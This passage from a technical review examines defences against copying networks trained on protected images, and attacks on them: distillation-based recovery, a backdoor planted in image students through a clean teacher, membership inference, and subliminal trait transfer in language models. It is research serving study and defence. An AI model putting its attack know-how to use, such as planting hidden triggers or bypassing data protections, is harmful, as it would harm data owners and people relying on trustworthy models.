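where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\eta$ is how far the centre of the random weights may move away from the surrogate. For $q=0.9$, $\sigma=0.8$ and $\eta=1$, the quantile is 0.994, so the limit lies close to the highest of the 1,000 accuracies. For their own noise on CIFAR-10 it was 13.72%. If somebody draws a network at random from any of these distributions, its accuracy will stay below that limit with a probability of at least 90%, apart from a small sampling error.

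The limit covers random draws, but an attacker with clean images does not change the weights at random. It is therefore compatible with the 72.37% that the recovery attack reached on the same kind of data, mostly with weight changes no larger than 1. That attack also began from an ordinarily trained network, while the certificate centres on a surrogate with special training. Against that surrogate, the attack reached only 12.98%. The certificate is correct for the networks it describes, but an attacker has no reason to choose one of them.

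Wang and colleagues did not calculate a certificate for UGEs. No low limit on accuracy could cover all possible weights, because the partner's network can learn weights from the altered images that reach 93.89% accuracy. A certificate would have to exclude weights close to the authorised network's, which is where a hacker who holds those weights would start.

### Steering a student through a clean teacher

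The undistillation loss relies on a protector being able to influence a student by changing only the images on which the student copies its teacher. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence for this in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*. They planted a hidden behaviour in students in this way, without changing the teacher or the distillation method. They wanted a student to label any deer as a frog if the picture had a small white square in one corner, and otherwise to work normally.

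An attacker gains little by adding the square to pictures of deer and labelling them "frog". The teacher ignores the square and still answers "deer", so a student that trains only on the teacher's outputs does the same. The researchers therefore first added faint noise to the deer pictures until the teacher classified them as frogs, then added the square and kept only the pictures that the teacher still classified as frogs. The student saw the square together with the answer "frog" and learned to connect the two.

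On CIFAR-10, students trained on the KL term alone labelled 99% of clean deer pictures with the square as frogs when the noise came from PGD, a standard method that adjusts an image in many small steps. Students trained without the manipulated pictures did so for 3%. Other kinds of noise were less effective, with 24% for a one-step method and 6% for CW. The researchers suggest that in these cases the teacher's answers were less stable, or that the student learned to rely on the noise instead of the square. In another test, they manipulated only a tenth of the deer pictures and still succeeded about 75% of the time.

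So images can pass unwanted behaviour to a student even when its teacher hasn't been tampered with. This supports the idea behind the undistillation loss, but it doesn't show that images can stop the student from learning everything else, since the students with the hidden behaviour were about as accurate on clean images as the others. The attack also depends on the teacher misclassifying the manipulated images, whereas the authorised network has to classify UGEs correctly, so a protector has less freedom than this attacker as well as a harder goal.

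### Later tests by others

UGEs appear to have had no published independent test, so their reported accuracies, including those for the undistillation loss, all come from the two researchers who proposed the method. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples* (2025) and *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) cite the UGE paper. In *Catch-Only-One*, which pursues a similar goal, Wang and colleagues mention UGEs as related work but do not include them in their experiments. They object that such data offers no protection once somebody runs an already trained network on it, which is a different problem from copying.

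## 2025: why a teacher's outputs carry what the data hides

Without the undistillation loss, hackers in most of Ye and Wang's tests learned far more from the altered images by copying the authorised network than by training on the labels. Ye and Wang call this a security risk but don't explain it. The likely reason is that the noise predicts an image's label but not the rest of the teacher's output for that image. This follows from how the two kinds of training work, but nobody appears to have tested it with a teacher that learned from deliberately altered images. The evidence comes from experiments on related problems, mostly from 2025 and 2026.

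### What the shortcut cannot predict

The argument assumes that the noise alone is enough to classify the published images. Besides error-minimising noise, Yu and colleagues tested noise designed to make a trained classifier give a particular wrong answer, which is probably closer to the noise in UGEs. A linear model matched every piece of this noise to its image's label. When the noise was designed to cause any wrong answer, the linear model still got 91.5% right. Nobody seems to have run this test on UGE noise.

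A student trained on labels has the same target for every image in a class, so it learns almost nothing more once it can classify the noise.

A student that copies the authorised network has a different target for each image. Suppose two chest X-rays both have the label "pneumonia", and the authorised network gives them these probabilities:

| | Pneumonia | Tuberculosis | Broken rib |
|---|---|---|---|
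| First X-ray | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Second X-ray | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Perhaps one of the second patient's ribs looks slightly damaged. If the noise indicates only the label, a student that relies on it has to give both X-rays the same probabilities $q$. Its average KL divergence from the teacher is then

$$-\sum_i \bar p_i \log q_i \;-\; \text{the average entropy of the teacher's outputs}$$

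where $\bar p$ is the mean of the two outputs. Only the first part depends on the student, and it is smallest when $q$ equals $\bar p$. The best such a student can do is therefore to give the mean for both X-rays. This leaves a KL divergence of 0.058 for the first and 0.045 for the second, or 0.051 on average (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms). To reduce it further, the student has to tell the two X-rays apart.

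The remainder is zero only if the teacher gives the same output for every image in a class. Its average over the classes is the conditional mutual information, and one 2025 defence trains a teacher to make this small.

At temperature 1, the gradient for each raw score is the student's probability minus the teacher's. When the student gives the mean, the gradients are −0.05, −0.05 and 0.10 for the first X-ray and 0.05, 0.05 and −0.10 for the second. They cancel out for any weight that affects both X-rays equally, such as one that responds only to the noise for "pneumonia", but not for weights that respond to ribs, so training changes the rib-sensitive weights next.

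What the student learns about ribs can also help it correctly label a clean X-ray of a broken rib. In Hinton and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, a student similarly learned to recognise most 3s without ever seeing one.

However, if the student starts by giving each diagnosis a probability of one third, learning only the noise still lowers its average KL divergence from 0.419 to 0.051, which is 88% of the possible improvement. The student may therefore learn the noise first and use the content only for small corrections. This would make it less accurate on clean images than a student trained on clean data, which could explain why copying usually recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

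The remainder doesn't have to come from content either. The authorised network's outputs may partly depend on the noise, which differs from image to image. The student could also memorise its output for each training image. Neither would help the student much on clean images.

The example also shows why a protector would want the authorised network to be very confident, which the undistillation loss probably encourages. Suppose both wrong-class probabilities were a hundred times smaller for each X-ray, with the rest going to pneumonia. The remainder would fall from 0.051 to 0.0005, leaving the student little to learn beyond the noise. But a hacker can raise the temperature. At temperature 4, the remainder is 0.0039, and the usual factor of $T^2$ raises its contribution to the loss to 0.06, so the differences between the two X-rays matter again.

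### Medical images with class-linked noise

The closest direct test comes from research on making medical classifiers more reliable. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the chest drain used to treat it, and a network may learn to detect the drain instead. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) tried to prevent this with a teacher trained on clean images.

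The shortcut was random noise added to the training images of one class only. The teacher trained on a fifth of the original data, without the noise. The student, a ResNet-18, trained on the rest, with the noise, and its loss gave equal weight to the true labels and the teacher's outputs. In the test images, the noise was equally common in both classes, so it no longer predicted the label.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

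| Images | Clean training data | Noisy data, labels only | Noisy data, copying the final outputs | Noisy data, also matching inner layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 0.709 | 0.489 | 0.606 | 0.689 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 0.749 | 0.521 | 0.632 | 0.775 |

Copying the final outputs recovered about half of what the student had lost to the noise. When Boland and colleagues used small visible squares as the shortcut, copying the outputs recovered between a third and two thirds.

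The student still relied heavily on the noise. Boland and colleagues compared how often the student detected the disease when the noise matched the pattern in the training data and when it contradicted that pattern. For chest X-rays, the two rates differed by 1.00 after training on labels and 0.83 after copying the final outputs, but only 0.13 after training on clean data. This fits the idea that the student learns the noise and uses the content for corrections.

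It is less clear that the gain came from the teacher's knowledge. Boland and colleagues also trained a student without a teacher, penalising confident predictions in its inner layers. It reached 0.635 on the chest X-rays and 0.753 on the skin lesions, better than the students that copied the final outputs. Discouraging overconfidence may therefore account for some of the improvement. There were also only two classes, so the teacher's output for each image amounted to a single number, with no separate probabilities for different wrong answers.

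Unlike Ye and Wang's teacher, this one had never trained on noisy images. The student also trained on the labels, which reward it for learning the noise. Ye and Wang's hacker leaves the labels out, so copying could work better in their attack.

The last column of the table suggests a stronger attack. Boland and colleagues attached small classifiers to the inner layers of the teacher and the student, and trained the student to match the teacher's predictions at several depths. This recovered nearly all of the lost performance on chest X-rays. A hacker with the authorised network's weights could do the same. The undistillation loss is computed only from the network's final outputs, and Ye and Wang don't test it against this attack.

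### Recovering data the student never saw

With ordinary images, it is hard to tell whether a student learned something from its teacher or could have worked it out by itself. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) avoided this problem by using random inputs with random labels, which have no pattern to discover, so the teacher could only memorise them. They then split the teacher's training data into two parts, trained a student on the teacher's soft labels for one part and tested it on the other. A student trained on ordinary labels can only guess on the held-out part, so any accuracy above chance has to come from the teacher.

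In a small example with 20 classes, the inputs were points on a plane. A student trained on soft labels for 60% of the points classified about 66% of the rest correctly, compared with about 6% for a student trained on hard labels.

The simplest case to analyse is logistic regression with two classes, A and B. The teacher consists of $d$ weights, one for each input dimension. It multiplies each input value by its weight and adds the results to get a score $z$. If $z$ is positive, it predicts A. The probability it gives to A is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so anyone who knows the probability can calculate $z$.

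Suppose there are two input dimensions and the teacher's weights are 1.5 and −0.5. The student gets two soft labels:

- The input (1, 1) has a probability of 0.731 for A, which means a score of 1. The two weights therefore add up to 1.
- The input (2, 0) has a probability of 0.953 for A, which means a score of 3. The first weight is therefore 1.5, and the second must be −0.5.

The student now has the teacher's exact weights and can compute the teacher's answer for any other input. For (−1, 2), the score is −2.5, so the teacher has memorised B. With the labels alone, the student would learn only that both inputs belong to A. Weights of 1 and 1 would also fit those labels, but they would give the wrong answer for (−1, 2).

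In general, each soft label gives the student one equation, and it needs $d$ independent equations to find $d$ weights. The student therefore identifies the teacher once it has as many soft labels as there are input dimensions. Behrens and Zdeborová confirmed this with 1,600 input dimensions and students that saw 80% of the teacher's data. The students got at least 99% of the held-out examples right once the teacher's dataset reached about 2,000 examples, of which they saw about 1,600.

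A teacher of this kind can memorise only about $2d$ random labels, so a student must see at least half of the largest dataset the teacher can memorise to recover the rest perfectly. With less, the student can still do better than guessing.

### Small probabilities and high temperatures

Neural networks with a hidden layer showed a similar but more abrupt effect. In one experiment with 100 classes, the student's accuracy levelled off during training, then jumped to 100% on both its own data and the held-out data. Behrens and Zdeborová think the student first memorised the soft labels and then found weights that reproduced the teacher's whole function.

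They compared this student with one trained on soft labels shuffled within each class. Each input got the soft label of another input with the same correct class, so the class stayed right but the finer details no longer matched the input. Before the jump, the two students had about the same training accuracy, but only the normal student went on to reproduce the teacher.

The same control would be a good test of the shortcut argument, though Ye and Wang did not try it. A hacker could run the altered images through the authorised network, shuffle its outputs within each class and train a student on them. If the argument is right, this student should do about as badly on clean images as a label-trained one, because the noise alone would predict everything predictable in its targets.

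Behrens and Zdeborová also removed parts of the soft labels. Setting just the smallest of the 100 probabilities to zero hurt the student's accuracy on held-out data, in a setting where it would otherwise have reproduced the teacher. Removing one class's probability from the soft labels of examples of all the other classes made the student much worse at recognising that class. But when they removed all the class's own examples and left the other soft labels alone, accuracy on it stayed high. Much of what the student learned about a class therefore came from the small probabilities given to it in examples of other classes.

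How much the small probabilities contribute depends on the temperature. Behrens and Zdeborová tested this on a task that does have a pattern, adding two numbers and giving the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 30% of the possible pairs and stopped when it had memorised them but not yet learned the rule.

At a temperature of 10, students with enough soft labels correctly answered all the held-out pairs that the teacher had memorised and failed on the others, as the teacher did. At 0.1, where soft labels are almost the same as ordinary labels, the students' results no longer depended on the teacher. With enough data, some even learned the rule that the teacher had not learned. A hacker who wants to copy as much as possible from the authorised network should therefore prefer a fairly high temperature, though the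 student will also copy more of the network's mistakes.

The largest test used GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with one of 1,000 random classes. The students trained on the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20.

| Share of the sequences the student saw | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
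| 80% | 65.2% |

Random guessing would give 0.1%. The teacher and the students all started from a pretrained GPT-2, which may have made copying easier.

These results are strong evidence that soft labels can contain much more information than the correct class. They are weaker evidence about protected images. A student trained on those might ignore some of the information in its teacher's outputs if the noise gives it an easier way to reduce most of its loss, and the students in these experiments had no such shortcut. The data were also artificial, and the students usually had the same architecture as the teacher, whereas a hacker may well want a different one.

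### Traces of individual images

Some researchers have proposed distillation to protect private data. A hospital could train a teacher on patient scans, use it to train a student on public images, and release only the student, which was never trained on the patient scans themselves. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether the student still reveals which images the teacher was trained on.

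Membership inference is finding out whether a particular image was in a network's training set. The attacker trains many networks, about half of them with the image, and records the score each gives to the image's correct class. This gives a range of typical scores for networks that trained on the image and another for those that didn't. The attacker then checks which range fits the score from the network under attack. To attack a student, Jagielski and colleagues repeated the whole process of training a teacher and distilling it.

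On CIFAR-10, after near-duplicates were removed, the teacher got 30,000 images and the student got about 14,700 others. Distillation made the attack less accurate on average, but it gave many images almost no protection. For 5% of the teacher's images, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points.

A second attack used only the teacher's outputs on the student's training images. In one case, Jagielski and colleagues tested whether the teacher had trained on a photograph of a red parrot. Using its outputs on ten other images, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only two of these images showed birds. The others had similar red colours, and the teacher's outputs for them were more bird-like if it had trained on the parrot.

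The trace of the parrot was therefore mostly in the score for "bird", even on images of other things. The teacher's output for a red car includes that score, which an ordinary label leaves out. Across the dataset, the second attack also worked much better with the score for the class of the image in question than with the score for the correct class of the image given to the teacher.

Temperature had a smaller effect than in Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments, but in the same direction. When Jagielski and colleagues lowered it from 4 to 0.1, the attack on the student found about a quarter as many of the teacher's images at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

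In Ye and Wang's setting, the altered images are public and everyone knows the partner trained on them, so their presence in the training set may not be a secret. The experiments are relevant here because the teacher was trained on natural photographs, and details of individual photographs passed to a student that was never trained on them. But the experiments test only whether a trace is detectable, and a detectable trace may barely improve the student's accuracy.

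### Subliminal learning

A student can even learn from outputs that appear unrelated to the task. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their best-known experiments use language models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train a student on the rest. The student may then say "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

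The effect in language models is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the settings of LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. It also usually weakened or disappeared when they tested the student with different standing instructions from those used in training. One student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers with the training instructions and 12.9% with none.

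Cloud and colleagues also had a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, which is closer to the attack on protected images. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated it 100 times. Their network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The experiment works as follows:

1. The teacher trains on MNIST digits in the ordinary way. Its loss uses only the ten digit outputs.
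2. The student begins with the same starting weights as the teacher.
3. The researchers create 60,000 images of random noise and run them through the teacher.
4. The student trains to match the teacher's three extra outputs on these images. It never sees a digit, a label or the teacher's digit outputs.

The students classified 55.28% of the MNIST test images correctly on average, with results ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would get about 10% right. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) says that Cloud and colleagues had also reported more than 50% with three extra outputs.

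The student needs to start with the same weights as the teacher. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment in which the student reached 75.16% with the same starting weights and 9.52% with different ones. It reached 73.11% when only the layers before the outputs could change, and 8.37% when those layers were frozen, so the student evidently learns through the layers that the digit outputs and the extra outputs share.

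A simplified calculation shows why. Let $\Delta$ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights. If this change is small, the teacher's extra outputs for an input differ from the untrained student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To compare the direction of this step with the teacher's own change, one can multiply the two:

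$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ \ge\ 0$$

The result is never negative, so whatever outputs the student copies, its weights move either partly toward the teacher's or at right angles to that direction. If the two networks start with different weights, they are too far apart for the approximation to hold.

The calculation strictly covers only the first training step, and real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured whether each step in copying the extra outputs also improved the student's digit classification. It did in 78% of steps, but the direction of the copying step and the direction that improves classification were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of only 0.0075. When they removed this small shared component from the training steps, accuracy fell to 10.14%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

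Li and colleagues also found that random noise worked better as a transfer set than real digits. A hacker with the same starting weights may therefore not need images that resemble the protected ones.

Subliminal learning probably didn't occur in Ye and Wang's tests, because the hackers' networks had different starting weights from the authorised network and often different architectures. It also gives a hacker little advantage, because someone who has the authorised network's starting weights can train that network on the published images.

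## 2025: outputs that say no more than the label

If a teacher gave the same output for every image in a class, copying it should help a hacker no more than the labels do. In *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (2025), Ye and colleagues trained classifiers to come close to this. They wanted to protect a network that its owner sells access to, so their training images carried no noise. Copies of their networks did worse than students trained without a teacher, but only by very small margins. The comparison also doesn't apply to a hacker who has only altered images.

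### Label smoothing and the definition of a distillable teacher

Ye and colleagues call a teacher distillable for a student network if at least one distillation method makes that student more accurate than the same network trained alone with label smoothing. Otherwise, the teacher is undistillable. The definition comes from Yang and Ye (2024), in *Markov Knowledge Distillation*, and covers only students that learn from the teacher's outputs, without access to its weights.

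Label smoothing moves a little of the probability in an ordinary label to the wrong classes. The target for each class becomes

$$(1-\epsilon)\,y+\frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

where $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, $K$ is the number of classes and $\epsilon$ sets the strength. With three diagnoses and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the target for a pneumonia X-ray is 0.933 for pneumonia and 0.033 for each of the other two. This discourages overconfidence and often improves accuracy.

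A student that copies a teacher also trains on softened targets, so it may benefit from the softening without learning anything from the teacher's knowledge. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) argued that distillation is useful only if it beats label smoothing, which is simpler. In Ye and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 reached 76.05% accuracy with ordinary labels and 78.76% with label smoothing, apparently under the same training schedule. A student with 78% accuracy would therefore beat the ordinary-label baseline but not the label-smoothing baseline.

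Ye and colleagues also justify their standard by saying that distillation turns into label smoothing as the temperature approaches infinity. This is true if the hacker softens only the teacher's outputs, because they then approach equal probabilities for all classes. In *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching*, Zheng and Yang (2024) found that this version produced better students than the usual one, which softens the student's outputs as well. In the usual version, the student can match the softened targets and still be very confident at temperature 1. Zheng and Yang's students trained this way at a temperature of 4 were more confident than students trained on ordinary labels.

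### Measuring how much the outputs vary

The conditional mutual information measures how far a teacher's outputs for a class lie from their mean:

$$\mathrm{CMI}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_i\,\|\,\bar p_{y_i}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the output for image $i$, and $\bar p_{y_i}$ is the mean output over all images with the same label. For the two pneumonia X-rays with different probabilities for a broken rib, this is the 0.051 that remained after the student learned the noise.

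Conditional mutual information (CMI) is a term from information theory. Suppose someone draws a diagnosis at random according to the network's probabilities. CMI measures how much, on average, the draw reveals about which image the network was given, when the correct label is already known. It is zero if all images with the same label get the same probabilities.

Yang, Hamidi and colleagues (2023) introduced CMI in *Conditional Mutual Information Constrained Deep Learning for Classification* to study ordinary classifiers. It measures how widely the outputs for each class spread around their mean. Among networks of the same family trained on ImageNet, the larger ones had lower CMI.

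There is good evidence that this variation helps students. Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes Conditional Distribution Estimation for Knowledge Distillation Based on Conditional Mutual Information*, fine-tuned teachers to increase it. The teachers became less accurate, but their students' accuracy rose by up to 3.32 points, and by up to 5.72 points when the students had only 5% of the training images. When the researchers removed all images of one class from a student's data, its accuracy on that class rose from 0% to as much as 84%. The teacher's variation evidently matters most when the student's data are poor, as they are for a hacker with altered images.

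Müller and colleagues had found a related effect in teachers trained with label smoothing. On MNIST, a teacher trained without it had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. With label smoothing, the teacher's error fell to 0.59%, but its student's rose to 0.91%. The smoothed teacher placed the training images of each class in a tight cluster, which removed most of the differences in how much each image resembled the other classes. Other researchers dispute that smoothing a teacher generally harms its students. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) reviews the disagreement and finds that copying such teachers at higher temperatures is ineffective.

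### Why one temperature is not enough

A teacher could lower its CMI at temperature 1 just by becoming more confident. In the two-X-ray example, this reduces the CMI to 0.0005 at temperature 1, but it rises to 0.0044 at temperature 3 and falls to 0.0003 at 20. Very low temperatures turn every output into the same one-class answer, and very high ones make all classes equally likely, so the outputs for different images differ most at temperatures in between. Ye and colleagues found that the CMI of an ordinary ResNet-50 peaked at temperatures between about 1.3 and 4 for three CIFAR-100 classes.

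The undistillation loss in Ye and Wang's method uses one fixed temperature, which leaves the hacker free to choose another. Ye and colleagues' loss instead looks for the worst temperature for each class:

$$\text{cross-entropy}\;+\;\lambda\sum_{c}\pi_c\,\max_{T}\,\mathrm{CMI}_c(T)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of images in class $c$, $\mathrm{CMI}_c(T)$ is the CMI of that class at temperature $T$, and $\lambda$ is a weight. Each class has its own maximum because a hacker could also use a different temperature for each class.

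In practice, the search covers values of $1/T$ from zero up to a chosen limit. A limit of 2, for example, covers all temperatures from 0.5 upwards. Copies became much less accurate once the limit was at least 1, where the range includes the teacher's unsoftened outputs ($T = 1$).

The exact maximum is awkward to optimise, so the training uses a smooth approximation over $N$ sampled temperatures:

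$$\frac{1}{\omega}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\,\omega\,\mathrm{CMI}_c(T_i)}\right)$$

A large $\omega$ makes the highest value dominate. If $\omega$ is 25 and the CMI is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 at three temperatures, the result is 0.76, close to the maximum. If the values are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, the result is 0.030, closer to their average of 0.027. The approximation therefore penalises the worst temperature heavily only while the outputs still vary a lot. This may be why $\omega$ hardly mattered. Between 1 and 30, it changed a student's accuracy only from 72.52% to 72.67%, and above 30 the exponentials often became too large for the computer.

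The mean output of a class depends on the network's weights and on every image in the class, so computing it exactly at each step would be slow. Ye and colleagues therefore alternate between updating the means and updating the network:

1. At the start of each pass through the data, they draw $N$ temperatures at random from the allowed range.
2. For each batch, they take a sample of images from every class, run them through the network and average the softened outputs at each temperature. These averages become the current class means.
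3. They hold the means fixed and take one ordinary training step to lower the total loss. Then they return to step 2 with the next batch.

This works because the mean gives the smallest average KL divergence, as in the two-X-ray example, so both steps lower the same quantity. Ye and colleagues report that the procedure takes only slightly longer than ordinary training. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) later applied the same measure to language models by transforming their raw scores.

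The finished networks were also at least as accurate as ordinary ones. Accuracy rose from 73.75% to 73.84% on CIFAR-100 for a VGG16, an older 16-layer image network, and from 73.31% to 73.69% on ImageNet for a ResNet-34. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 77.81% on CIFAR-100. Ye and colleagues report 78.72% for their method in the main comparison but 77.93% in a longer list of architectures, so the size of that improvement is unclear.

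The ResNet-50's outputs on test images were less confident than after ordinary training, with an average entropy of 0.102 compared with 0.064. The outputs can therefore be close to each other without being close to an ordinary label.

### Seven earlier defences against seven attacks

Ye and colleagues compared their method with seven earlier defences. Three alter the answers of a finished network. The other four are the stingy teacher, which releases only a few scores; the nasty teacher; its variant, the semantic nasty teacher; and a teacher trained with label smoothing. They attacked each teacher with seven distillation methods, including ordinary copying and high-temperature composition. Two others that matter for the results are decoupled distillation, which has separate loss terms for the correct class and the wrong classes, and Yang and Ye's Markov distillation, which adds a trainable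 transform.

The table shows results for a ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs. Label smoothing alone gave 78.76%.

| Defence | Ordinary copying | Best of the seven attacks | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers altered to misdirect the student's gradient | 77.76 | 78.79 | Markov |
| Answers altered by a trained generator | 78.04 | 79.06 | Markov |
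| Answers altered by a reversed sigmoid function | 77.78 | 78.88 | DIST |
| Stingy teacher | 78.96 | 79.02 | Markov |
| Nasty teacher | 78.41 | 79.26 | Decoupled |
| Semantic nasty teacher | 78.25 | 78.82 | Decoupled |
| Teacher trained with label smoothing | 77.72 | 79.37 | Decoupled |
| CMI-minimising teacher | 78.21 | 78.64 | Averaging |

For each earlier defence, at least one attack beat label smoothing, but no attack did for the new defence. The same was true of the other three teacher-student pairs on CIFAR-100, and of the pairs that Ye and colleagues tested on TinyImageNet and ImageNet, although they tested fewer defences on those two datasets. Markov distillation was the most reliable attack, beating label smoothing in 24 of the 28 combinations of earlier defences and pairs on CIFAR-100.

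The retest does not reproduce the large drops in accuracy from earlier studies. In Kundu and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 trained by ordinary distillation from a nasty ResNet-50 reached only 72.47% accuracy, compared with 78.41% in the retest. Temperature is a likely reason, because most attacks in the retest used a temperature of 4, and students of nasty teachers generally lose more accuracy at higher temperatures. Ye and colleagues also limited how much accuracy the nasty teacher could lose.

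### How much the small gaps mean

Half of the 28 winning margins against the earlier defences on CIFAR-100 are below 0.2 points. Some are large enough to be convincing, such as the 1.50 points by which a small VGG network beat label smoothing when it copied a nasty VGG16. The new teacher's best student was below the baseline in all eight pairs, but always by less than 0.3 points, and in one by only 0.03.

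Ye and colleagues give a spread for each average on the two smaller datasets. The spread is 0.29 for the ResNet-18 student of the nasty teacher and 0.08 for the corresponding label-smoothing student. They call these spreads variances but print them like standard deviations. If they are standard deviations, the 0.50-point gap between the two students is fairly clear. If they are variances, the standard deviations are 0.54 and 0.28, and three runs are too few to rule out chance. Choosing the best of seven attacks also favours the copy.

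Another test suggests that the printed spreads may be variances. For the small VGG network with label smoothing, the printed spread is 0.09. When Ye and colleagues trained this network with five random seeds, its accuracy ranged from 71.53% to 72.28%, with a variance of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.31. In the same test, the copy of the new ResNet-50 teacher was less accurate for all five seeds, by 0.09 to 0.27 points. This is some evidence of a real difference, but only for one pair and one attack.

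The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. Ye and colleagues tried 13 strengths of label smoothing, from 0.01 to 0.9, and write that they selected the one that "yielded a classification accuracy exceeding that of all knockoff students", meaning the copies. This cannot apply to the copies of earlier teachers, since many of them beat the baseline. If it applies to copies of the new teacher, the researchers chose the baseline so that those copies would fall short of it. A competitor would tune the distillation settings as well as the smoothing strength. Most of the attacks had fixed settings, and high-temperature composition used a temperature of only 20, whereas its inventors typically used 50 or more.

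The evidence that the new teacher is undistillable is weak. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof, and no finite number of tests could show that every possible method fails. Yang and Ye call a teacher that withstands a specific method "KD-resistant", a more modest term that fits these results better. Nasty teachers also withstood the best distillation methods that Yang and Ye tested, until they tried Markov distillation.

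The difference between the teachers is also small in practice, since a competitor would hardly care whether a copy is 78.64% or 79.26% accurate. Both figures are more than two points above the 76.05% that a ResNet-18 reached with ordinary labels, so the new teacher would also fail the test that most earlier papers used. The comparison with label smoothing suggests only that the competitor could have got most of this gain without any teacher.

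The averaging attack shows that low variation within classes may not be enough. It gives all images with the same label the same target, the average of the teacher's responses to them. This removes all the variation that the CMI measures. Even so, a ResNet-18 that copied a nasty ResNet-34 in this way on TinyImageNet reached 64.43%, compared with 63.56% for label smoothing. The average can still show that pneumonia resembles tuberculosis more than it resembles a broken rib, whereas label smoothing treats all wrong answers alike. A teacher with a CMI of zero could therefore still help a student that trains on clean images.

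### The right baseline for protected data

Ye and colleagues' definition fits a competitor who has clean, correctly labelled images. If copying doesn't beat label smoothing on those images, the competitor has no reason to copy. But a hacker with altered images cannot train the label-smoothing student the definition assumes.

In Ye and Wang's test without the undistillation loss, for example, copying the authorised network raised the plain network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 28 points, but it was still 11 points below what the plain network reached when trained on clean images. All ten copies in that experiment were less accurate than networks trained on clean images, so the attack would have failed every time by Ye and colleagues' standard.

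The fair comparison is with the best network that the same hacker could train without the teacher:

| What the hacker has | What to compare the copy with |
|---|---|
| Clean images with correct labels | Label smoothing on the clean images |
| Altered images with labels | The best training on the altered images, including label smoothing, greyscale and staged training |
| Altered images and a few clean labelled ones | The best training on both, including fine-tuning on the clean images |
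| Clean images without labels | A public pretrained model, or guessing if no model knows the classes |

Label smoothing probably isn't much better than ordinary labels for the second hacker, because it still gives every image in a class the same target, which a model can predict from the noise. But it would be worth testing, since Boland and colleagues' medical classifiers relied less on added noise when the training discouraged overconfidence. Ye and Wang compare their copies only with models trained on ordinary labels.

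A teacher with low CMI could be more useful against this hacker than against the competitor. If its outputs for the altered images were the same within each class at every temperature, the noise would predict those outputs as well as it predicts the labels, so even the averaging attack shouldn't help the hacker.

Ye and colleagues' method would require the partner to use a different loss, but Ye and Wang want the partner to train in the ordinary way. A protector could instead add the CMI to the generator's loss to find noise that makes the authorised network's outputs alike, but nobody seems to have tried this. The noise already has to satisfy three other losses, so it might not reduce the variation in outputs by much.

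The second obstacle is that hackers in Ye and Wang's setting have the authorised network's weights. Ye, Hamidi and colleagues proved in 2024 that a network's inner layers contain at least as much information about the image, beyond its label, as the outputs do. Making the outputs alike may leave that information in the inner layers, where a hacker who copies those layers can still get it.

### Labels for clean pictures

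An authorised teacher network whose outputs are no more informative than a label still provides the label. This is of little use for the published images, which already have labels, but a hacker with clean, unlabelled pictures of the same kind could run them through the teacher, use the top answer for each as its label, and train on the labelled pictures in the ordinary way.

Earlier results suggest roughly how accurate the hacker's network would be. Yu and colleagues' network reached 82.6% accuracy when trained on a clean tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set with correct labels. About 6% of the authorised network's labels would be wrong, so the hacker's network would probably be somewhat less accurate. The hacker may not need the authorised network for ordinary photographs, because CLIP can label most of them correctly, but would be more likely to need it for medical scans with unusual diagnoses.

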